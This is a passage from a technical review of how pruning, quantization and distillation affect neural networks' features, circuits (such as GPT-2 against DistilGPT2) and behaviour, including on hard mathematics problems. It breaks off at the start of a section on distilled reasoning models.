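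Duan also pruned each model until its perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit version. Pruning and quantization mostly damaged the same features. The features damaged by both methods made up 86% of those damaged by either in Pythia, and 79% in Gemma. Two unrelated sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 24% in Pythia and 37% in Gemma. Whether a feature is damaged therefore seems to depend more on the feature than on the compression method.

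A feature's peak strength was the best single predictor of survival. In Gemma, only 5% of the features in the lowest quarter survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92% in the highest. Frequent features were again more fragile than rare ones. Duan used a single dictionary, so shared seeds can't have caused this difference. Borobia and colleagues may therefore be right about the direction of the effect, even if their survival rates are inflated. But Duan left out features active on fewer than one token in a thousand, so his results don't cover the rarest ones.

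### Rare features and complex features

Kang and Kim found fewer rare features in students than in control networks, whereas Borobia and colleagues and Duan found that rare features survive best in pruned and quantized models. These results come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. Kang and Kim's teachers had few rare features to pass on, and training does little to make a student that starts from random weights learn a feature that appears in only a few images. The pruning and quantization studies compared a compressed model with the original, which already had the rare features in its weights. Pruning and quantization act on all the weights at once, however often a feature is active.

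None of the three studies scored its features for complexity, and a rare feature may be simple. Duan's finding about peak strength gives some reason for concern, because Fel and colleagues found that an image classifier's complex features were more sensitive to noise and contributed less to the outputs on average. If complex features in language models also tend to be weak, rounding should damage them first. But a feature that takes many layers to compute can still activate strongly.

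Slight damage to many features might also do more harm to computations that combine them than to those that use only one. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small language models, after aggressive quantization, still write rare words that they can no longer define. It proposes that producing a word may need only one usable feature, while defining it requires many at once, all of which quantization has slightly blurred. Errors could accumulate in the same way in a complex feature that a model builds from many simpler ones. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not examine the models' activations.

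## Circuit studies of distilled language models

Researchers trace circuits to find out whether a small model still combines its surviving features correctly, which a list of those features doesn't show. They have examined DistilGPT2 most closely, a student with half as many layers as its teacher, GPT-2. It can still continue a list of numbers, and it usually gives an event an end year later than its start year, but it can no longer work out who receives a drink in a sentence about two people. One explanation is that a shallow student loses long chains of computation and keeps those it can compress. The evidence for this is weak, partly because one of the circuits that survived seems to be about as long as the one that didn't.

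### How researchers trace a circuit

GPT-2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its smallest version has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). "L9H1" means head 1 in layer 9. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, while an MLP transforms the information at a single token. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum of activations.

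The main tool is activation patching, in which researchers copy one component's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Path patching limits the change to one route, such as from a head straight to the output, so researchers can see which components depend on which others. Ablation, a cruder method, usually replaces a component's activations with their average over many prompts, which removes whatever varies between prompts.

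The usual score in circuit studies is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. At a logit difference of 3, the correct token is e³, or about 20, times as likely as the wrong one. A negative value means the model assigns the wrong token a higher probability than the correct one.

Direct logit attribution divides the logit difference among the components without altering the model. The final activations are the sum of the components' outputs, so researchers can multiply each output by the weights that turn activations into logits. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit for "Mary" and 0.5 to the logit for "John", it contributes 1.5 to the difference. A head that only passes information to later heads contributes almost nothing by this measure, even if the answer depends on it.

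Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations in two networks whose neurons don't correspond. For each network, researchers make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and they centre the table by removing its averages. If K and L are the two tables,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨L, L⟩)

where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The score is 1 if both networks find the same inputs alike, and 0 if their similarities are unrelated.

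### Two circuits in GPT-2

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". This task is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it to 26 attention heads, which work in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads register that the name has appeared before, and where. Induction heads do the same by another route, with help from heads that look at the previous token.
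2. At the final word, four heads in layers 7 and 8 pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) therefore attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference with all other heads ablated. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They left the MLPs out of their account, although removing every MLP after the first layer makes the model fail at the task.

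The second circuit handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that heads in layers 5 to 9, including L9H1, bring the start year to the final token. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then do the comparison. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the probability of every year after 32, while the one in layer 11 favours roughly the next 50 years. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mostly through the later MLPs.

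### What DistilGPT2 can still do

Hugging Face developed DistilGPT2 by distilling the smallest GPT-2. The student has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and 82 million weights, compared with the teacher's 124 million. Hugging Face copied its starting weights from every other teacher layer. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested both models on 1,000 prompts for each circuit.

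| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Indirect object: mean logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than: accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-than: probability given to valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

The student picked the correct indirect object less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that the student favours "John" because that name appears twice. The preference is mild, since a logit difference of −0.47 makes "John" about 1.6 times as likely as "Mary". In direct logit attribution, no student layer added more than 0.017 in favour of the correct name, while GPT-2's layer 9 added 2.74.

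Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that overall measures such as perplexity would hide this loss, but the student's perplexity was about 50% higher than the teacher's on both text collections they tried. Perplexity therefore did show that the student was much worse, but not what it was worse at. CKA was no more specific, falling from nearly 1 in the early layers to 0.79 in the late ones when they paired layers by relative depth.

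### Two accounts of the failed circuit

Haskins and Adams also tested indirect object identification on these two models. On 100 prompts, GPT-2 had a logit difference of 3.26 and DistilGPT2 one of −0.29, nearly the same as Faumi and Sumanathilaka's scores. Yet Haskins and Adams's main text describes patterns of transfer similar to those in a task the student can do, which sounds like the opposite of Faumi and Sumanathilaka's "complete mechanistic collapse".

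Small differences between such scores mean little, because the scores depend on the prompts and on what counts as correct. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. In both comparisons with DistilGPT2, however, only the teacher can do the task.

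Two studies reached different conclusions about how much of the teacher's circuit survives in the student. Haskins and Adams found an almost identical copy of a previous-token head and weaker versions of an induction head and a name-mover. Their candidate name-mover, L5H2 in the student's last layer, attends to the correct name much less than the teacher's head does. Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched for name-movers among the 20 student components with the largest direct attribution. Their best matches were in layers 0 and 1, and none attended more to the correct name than to the wrong one, even where the overall attention pattern correlated with the teacher's at 0.78. Applying Faumi and Sumanathilaka's measure of name preference to L5H2 would show whether anything like a name-mover survives.

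Faumi and Sumanathilaka also patched seven student heads, with little effect on the answer. But they chose heads with the same layer and head numbers as those in the teacher's circuit. According to Haskins and Adams, the teacher's previous-token head L4H11, for example, corresponds to L2H11 in the student, so patching the student's L4H11 probably tested an unrelated head. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that the student lacks the early part of the circuit.

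Both papers can be right if the student contains parts of the circuit that no longer work together to produce the answer. Some of the features are then still present, but the student doesn't use them for this task.

### The head that moved from layer 9 to layer 4

For the greater-than task, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the student's L4H1 attends to almost the same tokens as the teacher's L9H1, which they call the comparison head (average correlation 0.945). They conclude that the student actively remapped the teacher's mechanism into a lower layer.

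According to Hanna and colleagues, however, L9H1 brings in the start year and the MLPs compare it. The matching attention patterns show that both heads attend to the same positions, but what the heads do with the information there may have changed. Haskins and Adams studied the same pair of heads on lists of numbers and checked which tokens each head's output favoured. The last number in the list was among the top five tokens on 59% of prompts for the teacher's head, but only 4% for the student's. The next number was among the top five on 87% of prompts for the teacher's head and 97% for the student's. The student's head seems to have specialised in favouring the next number, whereas the teacher's often favoured the last one too.

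The student's MLPs in layers 4 and 5 contribute strongly to its answers, so they may well do the comparison now. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they haven't traced the complete path from the start year to the output.

L4H1 may be the teacher's L9H1, modified by further training, rather than the result of remapping. Haskins and Adams matched seven heads between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. Four of the pairs have the same head number within their layers, where chance would give fewer than one. In these four pairs, the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9 correspond to the student's layers 2, 3 and 4. The likely reason is that these student layers started as copies of those teacher layers.

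If so, the student's layer 4 also started with copies of two name-movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and its layer 3 started with copies of two of the heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Training must have changed these heads or left them without the input they need, perhaps because layers they relied on were missing. Testing whether the student's L4H6 and L4H9 still copy names would distinguish the two cases.

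A model can also score well on the greater-than task without comparing years. If start years were distributed evenly from 02 to 98, a model that ignored them and spread its prediction evenly over the years 50 to 99 would give valid years an average probability of 0.75, the same as DistilGPT2. DistilGPT2 is not doing exactly this, because patching activations that carry the start year changed its answers substantially, but a partial shortcut could raise its score. Hanna and colleagues guarded against this by also measuring how sharply the probability rises just after the start year. The same measurement on DistilGPT2 would show how precisely it compares years. In the name task, by contrast, the obvious shortcut of repeating the more frequent name gives the wrong answer.

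### Continuing a list of numbers

The main study by Haskins and Adams uses prompts such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", which continue until the model has to supply the next number. The logit difference was 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2. To find each model's circuit, they ablated components one at a time and kept those whose ablation lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. The table shows how much the logit difference fell when they ablated the main heads.

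| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | 28% (L1H5) | No matching head |
| Detects the numbers | 33% (L4H4) | 88% (L2H4) |
| Moves them to the final token | 42% (L7H11) | 73% (L3H11) |
| Finds the successor | 35% (L9H1) | 78% (L4H1) |

The student had dropped the teacher's head that detects similar items, although a probe suggested that this head mainly encodes the previous number. It had also usefully dropped an MLP that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number. Two other teacher MLPs, in layers 9 and 10, seem to have merged into the student's MLP in layer 4. Its activations had similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 to theirs, and the correct number first emerged at this stage in both models.

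Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer components. The percentages make this effect look larger than it is, because the student started from a smaller logit difference. In absolute terms, ablating the head that moves the numbers reduced the logit difference by about 2.5 in the teacher and 2.7 in the student. The gap is wider for number detection, where the reductions were 2.0 and 3.3.

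Ablating a component lowered performance by an average of 3.1% in the teacher and 12.2% in the student. If the same total effect were spread over half as many components, the average drop would double, so size alone could account for a factor of about two in this fourfold difference. Haskins and Adams also expect the student to cope less well with unusual inputs. This is plausible, but the ablation results don't show it, because a network can be more sensitive to losing components without being worse on unfamiliar text.

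They repeated parts of the study on two other teacher-student pairs. DistilBERT, a six-layer student of the language model BERT, had also lost the head that detects similar items. One of its MLPs had activations very similar to those of a teacher MLP (0.93), yet ablating it reduced the student's performance by 5% and the teacher's by 77%. Here the representation persists while the model's use of it changes. However, DistilBERT barely manages the task. Its logit difference was 0.49 on 100 prompts and −0.17 on a larger set, so percentage changes from that baseline are unreliable.

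The third pair was Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B, which its developers made by removing half of Llama's 32 layers and then distilling the original model into what remained. The student did slightly better than its teacher on number sequences but was more sensitive to ablation. Eight of its components each lowered performance by at least 20% when ablated, compared with two of the teacher's. Haskins and Adams didn't trace full circuits in models of this size.

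### A score for matching circuits

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic alignment score. They match each teacher component with the most similar student component and compute

alignment = average of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of the two components' activations. I_T and I_S are their influences, meaning how much ablating each one hurts performance, relative to the most influential component in the same model. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

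Adding noise to the student's activations lowered the score, as it should. The pair GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.945 on number sequences, and the pair Llama and Minitron scored 0.978. But GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 also scored 0.918 on indirect object identification, a task DistilGPT2 cannot do.

The alignment score gives every teacher component equal weight in its average, though most have almost no influence on a given task. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs. If 146 of them had no influence in either model but had a similarity of 0.95, and the ten important ones had no counterpart in the student, the alignment would still be 0.89. Weighting each pair by its influence in the teacher would make the score much more sensitive to a broken circuit.

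### Whether long chains are the ones lost

Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that distillation preserves a circuit if its critical computations fit within the student's depth and destroys it otherwise. This is a candidate explanation that needs testing on more circuits. Testing it requires measuring a circuit's length independently of whether the circuit survived. The number of successive steps is a better measure than the position of the last head, because all the circuits discussed here extend to layer 9 or beyond in GPT-2.

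| Task | Main steps in GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Detect the repeated name, pass this on, copy the other name | Fails |
| Greater-than | Bring in the start year, compare through several MLPs | Mostly succeeds |
| Digits in order | Detect the numbers, move them, find the last one, compute the next | Succeeds |

The name circuit needs three attention heads in sequence, or four if it goes through the induction heads, and six layers are enough for either. The digit circuit seems to be about as long, yet the student kept it and runs it in layers 2 to 4. Theorems about functions that need great depth don't help here either, since they concern much longer computations.

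Two further results from Haskins and Adams count against the proposal. When they replaced the digits with number words ("four, five, six"), the logit difference was 3.81 for GPT-2 and −1.64 for DistilGPT2. The computation for words may involve extra steps, but DistilGPT2's failure could equally reflect how often such lists appeared in its training data. DistilBERT, which also has six layers, did identify indirect objects, with a logit difference of 3.69 compared with BERT's 5.27. Six layers are therefore enough for at least one kind of language model to do the task, although BERT-type models process the text on both sides of the missing word and so may use a different method.

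Distillation may not be responsible for any of this. DistilGPT2 differs from its teacher in depth, size and training, and neither paper includes a control network. The most useful control would start from the same six copied layers and train on the same text without GPT-2's outputs. If it also failed on names and succeeded on digits, the cause would be the removal of layers or the training text. An experiment needing less compute would train DistilGPT2 briefly on sentences about people giving things to each other. If it learned to name the recipient for new names and in new kinds of sentence, six layers would be enough for the task, and the failure would come from the original training.

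### Training a student to copy a circuit

Ordinary distillation rewards the right output however the student produces it. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, add a reward for resembling the teacher inside a known circuit. Their loss is

loss = error on the teacher's answers + 0.5 · Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum covers matched pairs of student and teacher heads. Only the student's circuit heads change during training, and they make up 11% to 15% of all its heads.

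Wadhwa and colleagues studied a Llama teacher model with 8 billion weights and two students, the smaller of which has 1 billion. In the entity-tracking task, the model reads which object is in which box and has to say what a given box contains. In the other task, it has to say what a character in a story believes, which may differ from what is true. They measured the accuracy of the whole model and of the circuit alone, with all other attention heads ablated.

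| Training of the 1B student | Boxes: whole model | Boxes: circuit | Beliefs: whole model | Beliefs: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| All weights, teacher's answers | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Same, plus CKA with random heads | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
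| Same, plus CKA with whole layers | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Same, plus CKA with matched heads | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The teacher scored 0.85 on boxes and 0.76 on beliefs. Matching heads gave the best result on both tasks, but on boxes it beat ordinary distillation from the teacher's probabilities by only one point. The significance tests compare matching heads with training on the teacher's answers and with matching whole layers, but not with ordinary distillation.

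The random-head control shows that the choice of pairs matters, because matching random heads made the student worse than no training. The pairing method is crude, though. It pairs heads whose ablation has a similar effect on accuracy, but two heads can be equally important while performing different functions. It also measures a teacher head's effect against the student's starting accuracy, not the teacher's. Since the teacher starts 17 points higher on boxes, this biases the matches towards the teacher's most important heads, regardless of their function.

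Wadhwa and colleagues then tested whether the 1B student had learned the teacher's mechanism for the box task or had only improved its score. On new prompts, circuit distillation raised the CKA between matched heads from 0.37 to 0.71, while training on answers alone raised it to 0.41. The matching therefore carries over to new prompts, but the loss was designed to increase it, so attention is a more independent check. In the teacher, certain heads attend to the object in the requested box. The three matching student heads with the clearest counterparts gave that object 37% of their attention before training, 44% after training on answers and 56% after circuit distillation.

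Path patching gives the best evidence, because the loss doesn't directly reward a head for having the right effect on the output. Wadhwa and colleagues ranked the matched heads in each model by this effect. The correlation between the student's ranking and the teacher's was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers and 0.55 after circuit distillation. With only 34 pairs of heads, some of the difference between 0.27 and 0.55 could be chance. They tested only the last stage of the circuit, the heads that fetch the object, so the earlier stages might still work differently in the student.

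Part of the mechanism therefore probably transferred, but the student already had a weak version of it. Wadhwa and colleagues require this for their method, because otherwise the student would have no heads to match. Their result shows that a student can learn to use an existing circuit more as its teacher does, but not whether the method could restore a circuit that has stopped working, such as the name circuit in DistilGPT2.

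## Behavioural tests: which inputs and abilities suffer

Tracing a circuit takes so much work that researchers have done it for only a few narrow tasks. It is much easier to run a large network and its smaller version on thousands of inputs and compare their outputs. Some inputs and abilities suffer much more than others. Pruned image classifiers change their answers mainly on ambiguous or unusual pictures, pruned language models lose facts before they lose the ability to learn from examples, and quantized models can score much lower on the hardest mathematics problems. These results don't establish that complex features disappear first, because rare training data, nearly tied scores and long answers can produce similar patterns.

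We can infer more about a network's features from its correct outputs than from its errors. If a network correctly flags "())(" and many other tricky lines of code as unbalanced, it must be pairing brackets or doing something equivalent. If it fails, it may lack the feature, have it but not use it, or give it slightly too little weight.

### How often students agree with their teachers

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, whether or not they are correct. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured it mainly as the share of test inputs on which both networks choose the same class. Small digit classifiers reached over 99% agreement when the student was given enough images. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student agreed with a ResNet-56 teacher on less than 80% of test images, even with many artificial images added to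 its training set. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, their best training recipe reached 86% agreement.

Even these figures overstate how much the students learned from their own teachers. Two networks with accuracies of 95% and 75% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both are right on at least that many. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained other students to imitate a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

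Lack of capacity can't explain the mismatch in self-distillation, so the main problem seems to be training. A ResNet-20 student matched its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of weights:

starting weights = λ · (teacher's trained weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

Training settled on a poor solution when λ was 0.25 or less, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when λ was 0.375. The student can therefore match the original almost perfectly, but training doesn't find that solution when it starts far from the original's weights. Pruned networks start from the original's weights, so they may stay closer to the original than students that start from random weights, although Stanton and colleagues did not test this.

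A student with low fidelity may still have its teacher's features. In the ResNet-20 experiments, the CKA between student and teacher activations was 0.89 to 0.94, yet the two networks disagreed on 23% of test images. The teacher's accuracy was only about 71%, so the top classes probably had similar scores on many of these images.

A student that agrees more with its teacher also doesn't always perform better. When artificial images raised the ResNet-56 student's agreement with its single teacher, its accuracy fell. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

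### Which cues a student learns

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues changed one property of the input at a time to find out what a student's answers depend on. Their images contained up to three cues to the class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of a clothing item, and the position of a box of random pixels. They trained ResNet-18 teachers and students on images with different combinations of these cues, then tested which cues each student could use.

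When the box predicted the class in both networks' training images, the student learned that cue almost perfectly and largely ignored the photograph. The teacher had the same bias towards the simplest cue, so in this case the student copied it faithfully. But a student could also learn a cue its teacher had never used. If the teacher classified by the box, and the clothing always matched the box in the student's training images, the student could learn to classify by the clothing.

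Wu and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing complex features. The inputs are strings of bits, and the teacher has learned a hard rule in which control bits select one of several groups of bits and the answer is whether that group's sum is odd. The student's examples may also contain a simple cue, where the answer matches whether the sum of two other bits is odd.

When the simple cue matched the answer in every example, the student never learned the hard rule, although it had the same architecture as its teacher. When the cue matched in only some examples, the student did learn the rule, but the more often the cue matched, the more training it needed. A student can therefore fail to learn a complex feature that its teacher uses. The choice of examples caused this failure. When the cue always matches, a student that uses it can give the same answers as one that follows the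 hard rule, so the loss can't distinguish them.

Jacobian matching gives the student more information. The Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input number changes slightly. A student that relies on the box is sensitive to different pixels from a teacher that relies on the photograph, so Wu and colleagues added a penalty for the difference:

‖J_student(x) − J_teacher(x)‖²

With this penalty, students learned the hard rule for bit strings in fewer steps, as long as the simple cue failed in some examples. The effect was small in the image experiments.

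Wu and colleagues also tried contrastive distillation, which trains the student so that an auxiliary network can match student and teacher activations that come from the same image. It brought the student's probabilities closest to the teacher's but reduced accuracy by about 40%. They suggest that longer training might eliminate this drop.

The closer match may partly reflect lower confidence. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 99%. A student that gives each class 50% has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.64 from the teacher, while one that gives the correct class 1% has a divergence of 4.5. An uncertain student can therefore appear to match its teacher better than a confident one that makes some mistakes.

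### Properties students inherit without being shown them

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered colours, so that its predictions would not depend on colour. They then distilled it into a ResNet-18 using only photographs with normal colours. The teacher classified a photograph and a recoloured copy the same way 92.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the student and 71.3% for the control network. Distillation closed about half the gap between the control network and the teacher. The effect was much smaller when the teacher had not been trained on altered colours.

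Students also inherit their teacher's weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues made tiny changes to images that caused the teacher to misclassify them. These images fooled the control 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, distillation did not make the student more likely to be fooled.

Ojha and colleagues explain the inheritance geometrically. A label shows only which side of the teacher's decision boundary an example is on, while the teacher's probabilities also indicate how far away the boundary is. For a linear classifier with m inputs, the exact scores on m + 1 suitable examples determine all the weights. Stanton and colleagues' results show that this guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but the probabilities still constrain the student on inputs outside its training data. In one test,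 the teacher was trained on grey and coloured digits and the student only on grey ones. The similarity of their decision boundaries on coloured digits was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for a control.

ImageNet photographs show objects in many colours, so a teacher's probabilities can show that colour hardly affects its answers. But when the simple cue in Wu and colleagues' bit strings always matched the answer, no example showed which rule the teacher was following.

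A student that ignores colour may just be relying more on features it would have learned anyway. The colour experiment therefore shows that distillation can change which features a student uses, but not that it can pass on a complex feature the student would otherwise lack.

### Images on which pruned networks change their answers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels. They counted an image as affected if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among 30 unpruned ones. They used the same measure for quantized networks.

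| Networks | Accuracy | Affected images (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 2,093 |

The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. The participants judged that 44% of the affected images required distinguishing closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the unaffected images. Affected images were also more likely to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% versus 9%) or to show several objects (59% versus 40%).

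Closely related classes often differ in small details, so the first finding would make sense if pruning removed complex features. But two classes also nearly tie on these images, so a small shift can change the most common label. Suppose 16 of the unpruned networks label an image "cradle" and 14 label it "bassinet". If the pruned networks split 14 to 16, the image counts as affected, although each count has changed by only two.

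Rounding weights from 32 to 16 bits typically changes each one by less than 0.05%, which could hardly remove a feature. Yet it affected 2,019 images, more than pruning 30% of the weights did, which suggests a noise floor of around 2,000 images. Pruning half the weights affected only 174 more images than rounding did, while pruning 90% affected about 3,100 more, so only heavy pruning had a clear effect. Even those 3,100 images might have had thin margins, since heavier pruning shifts the scores further.

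Another possible cause is that some kinds of image are rare. Hooker and colleagues found that uncommon attributes were overrepresented among affected images, and they suggest that large networks use much of their capacity for atypical examples. However, a rare attribute is not necessarily complex.

Image noise harmed pruned networks more than unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, accuracy was 40% lower than without pruning on images with one kind of added noise, but only 8% lower on images with altered brightness. In Fel and colleagues' classifier, complex features were the most sensitive to noise, so a pruned network that had lost them might cope with noise better. The greater harm from noise is therefore some evidence against a wholesale loss of complex features, although pruning could also have made simple features less resistant to noise.

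### Facts and rules in pruned language models

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four language models with 13 to 33 billion weights and measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact from training | 30–40% |
| Find the answer in a supplied text | 50–60% |
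| Follow a supplied text that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Infer a classification rule from 32 examples | 60–70% |

The rules in the last task were linear formulas, small neural networks and decision trees, each applied to four whole numbers. Inferring such a rule seems to take more computation than recalling who wrote a novel, so this result counts against the idea that complex abilities always suffer first. Jin and colleagues also made the linear task harder by adding more numbers to each example, and pruned models still kept their performance.

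However, the 5% limit is more lenient for tasks where guessing earns a good score. With two classes, a drop in accuracy from 60% to 57% is within the limit but removes 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. A model might also succeed without inferring the rule, for example by copying the label of the most similar example.

Jin and colleagues suggest that storing more facts takes more weights, while one small set of weights may handle many kinds of learning from examples. If so, pruning mainly reduces a network's capacity to store facts and needn't shorten its chain of computation. They found a similar pattern in smaller models trained from scratch, which suggests that it isn't specific to pruning.

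The early loss of facts may be compatible with the finding in the feature inventories that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones. A single fact may come up far less often than any feature those studies could measure reliably, and recalling it may depend on several features at once.

### Small weights and weak components

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue that small weights contain knowledge that language models need for difficult tasks. In one test, they removed a model's smallest weights and gave it multiple-choice questions. They could remove up to 14% of the weights without lowering accuracy when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none, which they treat as the hardest version of the task. Further training did not repair the damage to difficult tasks. The damage from quantization did not increase with difficulty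 in the same steady way.

Their measures of difficulty include less training data, more answer options, a longer text to search and a larger gap between human and model performance. None measures how many steps of computation a task requires.

The number of options also affects the score directly, because Yin and colleagues divide the loss of accuracy by the original accuracy. Suppose pruning reduces a model to guessing. With two options, its accuracy might fall from 80% to 50%, a relative loss of 38%. With four, it might fall from 70% to 25%, a relative loss of 64%. The harder, four-option version shows a larger loss, although the model has lost all its ability in both cases.

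Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, report what looks like the opposite result. They often improved a language model's answers by removing what they call higher-order components of its weights, with no further training. Their method, LASER, treats the table of weights in each selected layer as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength, and removes the weakest ones. These components are unrelated to complexity order.

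The two results are compatible because a strong pattern can consist entirely of small weights. In a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights that all equal 0.01 except for a single 1, the uniform pattern has a strength of about 10, and the large weight adds a pattern with a strength of about 1. Pruning the smallest weights would destroy the stronger pattern, while LASER would remove the weaker one first. The LASER result shows that removing part of a network's computation can help, as Ren and colleagues' replacement test suggested for image classifiers. It doesn't show that weak components are useless in general, because Sharma and colleagues chose which layers to change.

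### Quantized models and hard mathematics problems

Recent studies test compressed models on problems that require long written solutions. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) examined quantized versions of models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. It classes a drop in score of up to 1 percentage point as lossless, 1 to 3 points as fair, and more than 3 as risky. With the best methods, storing the weights in 4 bits was nearly lossless, while 3 bits was risky. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, 4-bit storage lowered the average score from 48.72% to 47.36%, which is only fair. The worst settings in the same comparison lowered it to about 2%.

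The 4-bit result contrasts with Duan's feature inventory, in which fewer than 15% of features passed the survival threshold at 4 bits. Different models and Duan's simpler rounding may explain much of the contrast, but a model may also be able to solve problems with slightly noisy features.

Jin and colleagues' models kept some abilities with 60% to 70% of their weights removed, but this doesn't establish a general threshold for pruning, because the tasks needed only short answers. A reasoning model has to write many steps in a row, so it might tolerate much less pruning.

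*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Instruct models on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, quantized models could score more than 6 to 10 points below the originals, even among the larger models. Scores changed less in subjects that depend more on recall or simple arithmetic.

Harder problems usually need longer solutions, which could explain the larger loss even if quantization damages complex features no more than simple ones. Suppose the original model gets each step right 99% of the time and the quantized one 98.5%, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. On a 5-step problem, accuracy falls from 95.1% to 92.7%. On a 30-step problem, it falls from 74.0% to 63.5%. The loss is more than four times as large on the longer problem, even though the damage to each step is the same.

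An earlier paper also called *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) concludes that quantization particularly harms conceptual and computational steps. It also reports that quantized models did better than the originals on some kinds of step, so it is important to count improvements as well as failures. The later paper's error analysis includes only problems that the original model solved and the quantized version did not. If quantization changed answers at random without lowering average accuracy, it would still produce such failures, and the analysis would miss an equal number of improvements.

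Comparing problems whose solutions have the same number of written steps would remove the effect of length. If quantized models still lost more accuracy on problems where each step requires a longer internal computation, that would be much better evidence of damage to complex features. The two mathematics studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the safe bit widths may differ for current models.

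## Distilled reasoning models: the teacher's reasoning or its text

Engineers also use long written solutions to train small reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in text before they answer. A student trained on a stronger model's solutions often becomes much more accurate. But its training data contains only the teacher's text, so it may learn to write similar text without learning the computations that produced it. Most studies compare only the texts. A few examine the students' activations and find changes there, but they don't show that a student computes its steps the way its teacher does.

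### How engineers distil a reasoning model

A large reasoning model learns mainly through reinforcement learning. It writes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The text it writes before each answer is its reasoning trace.

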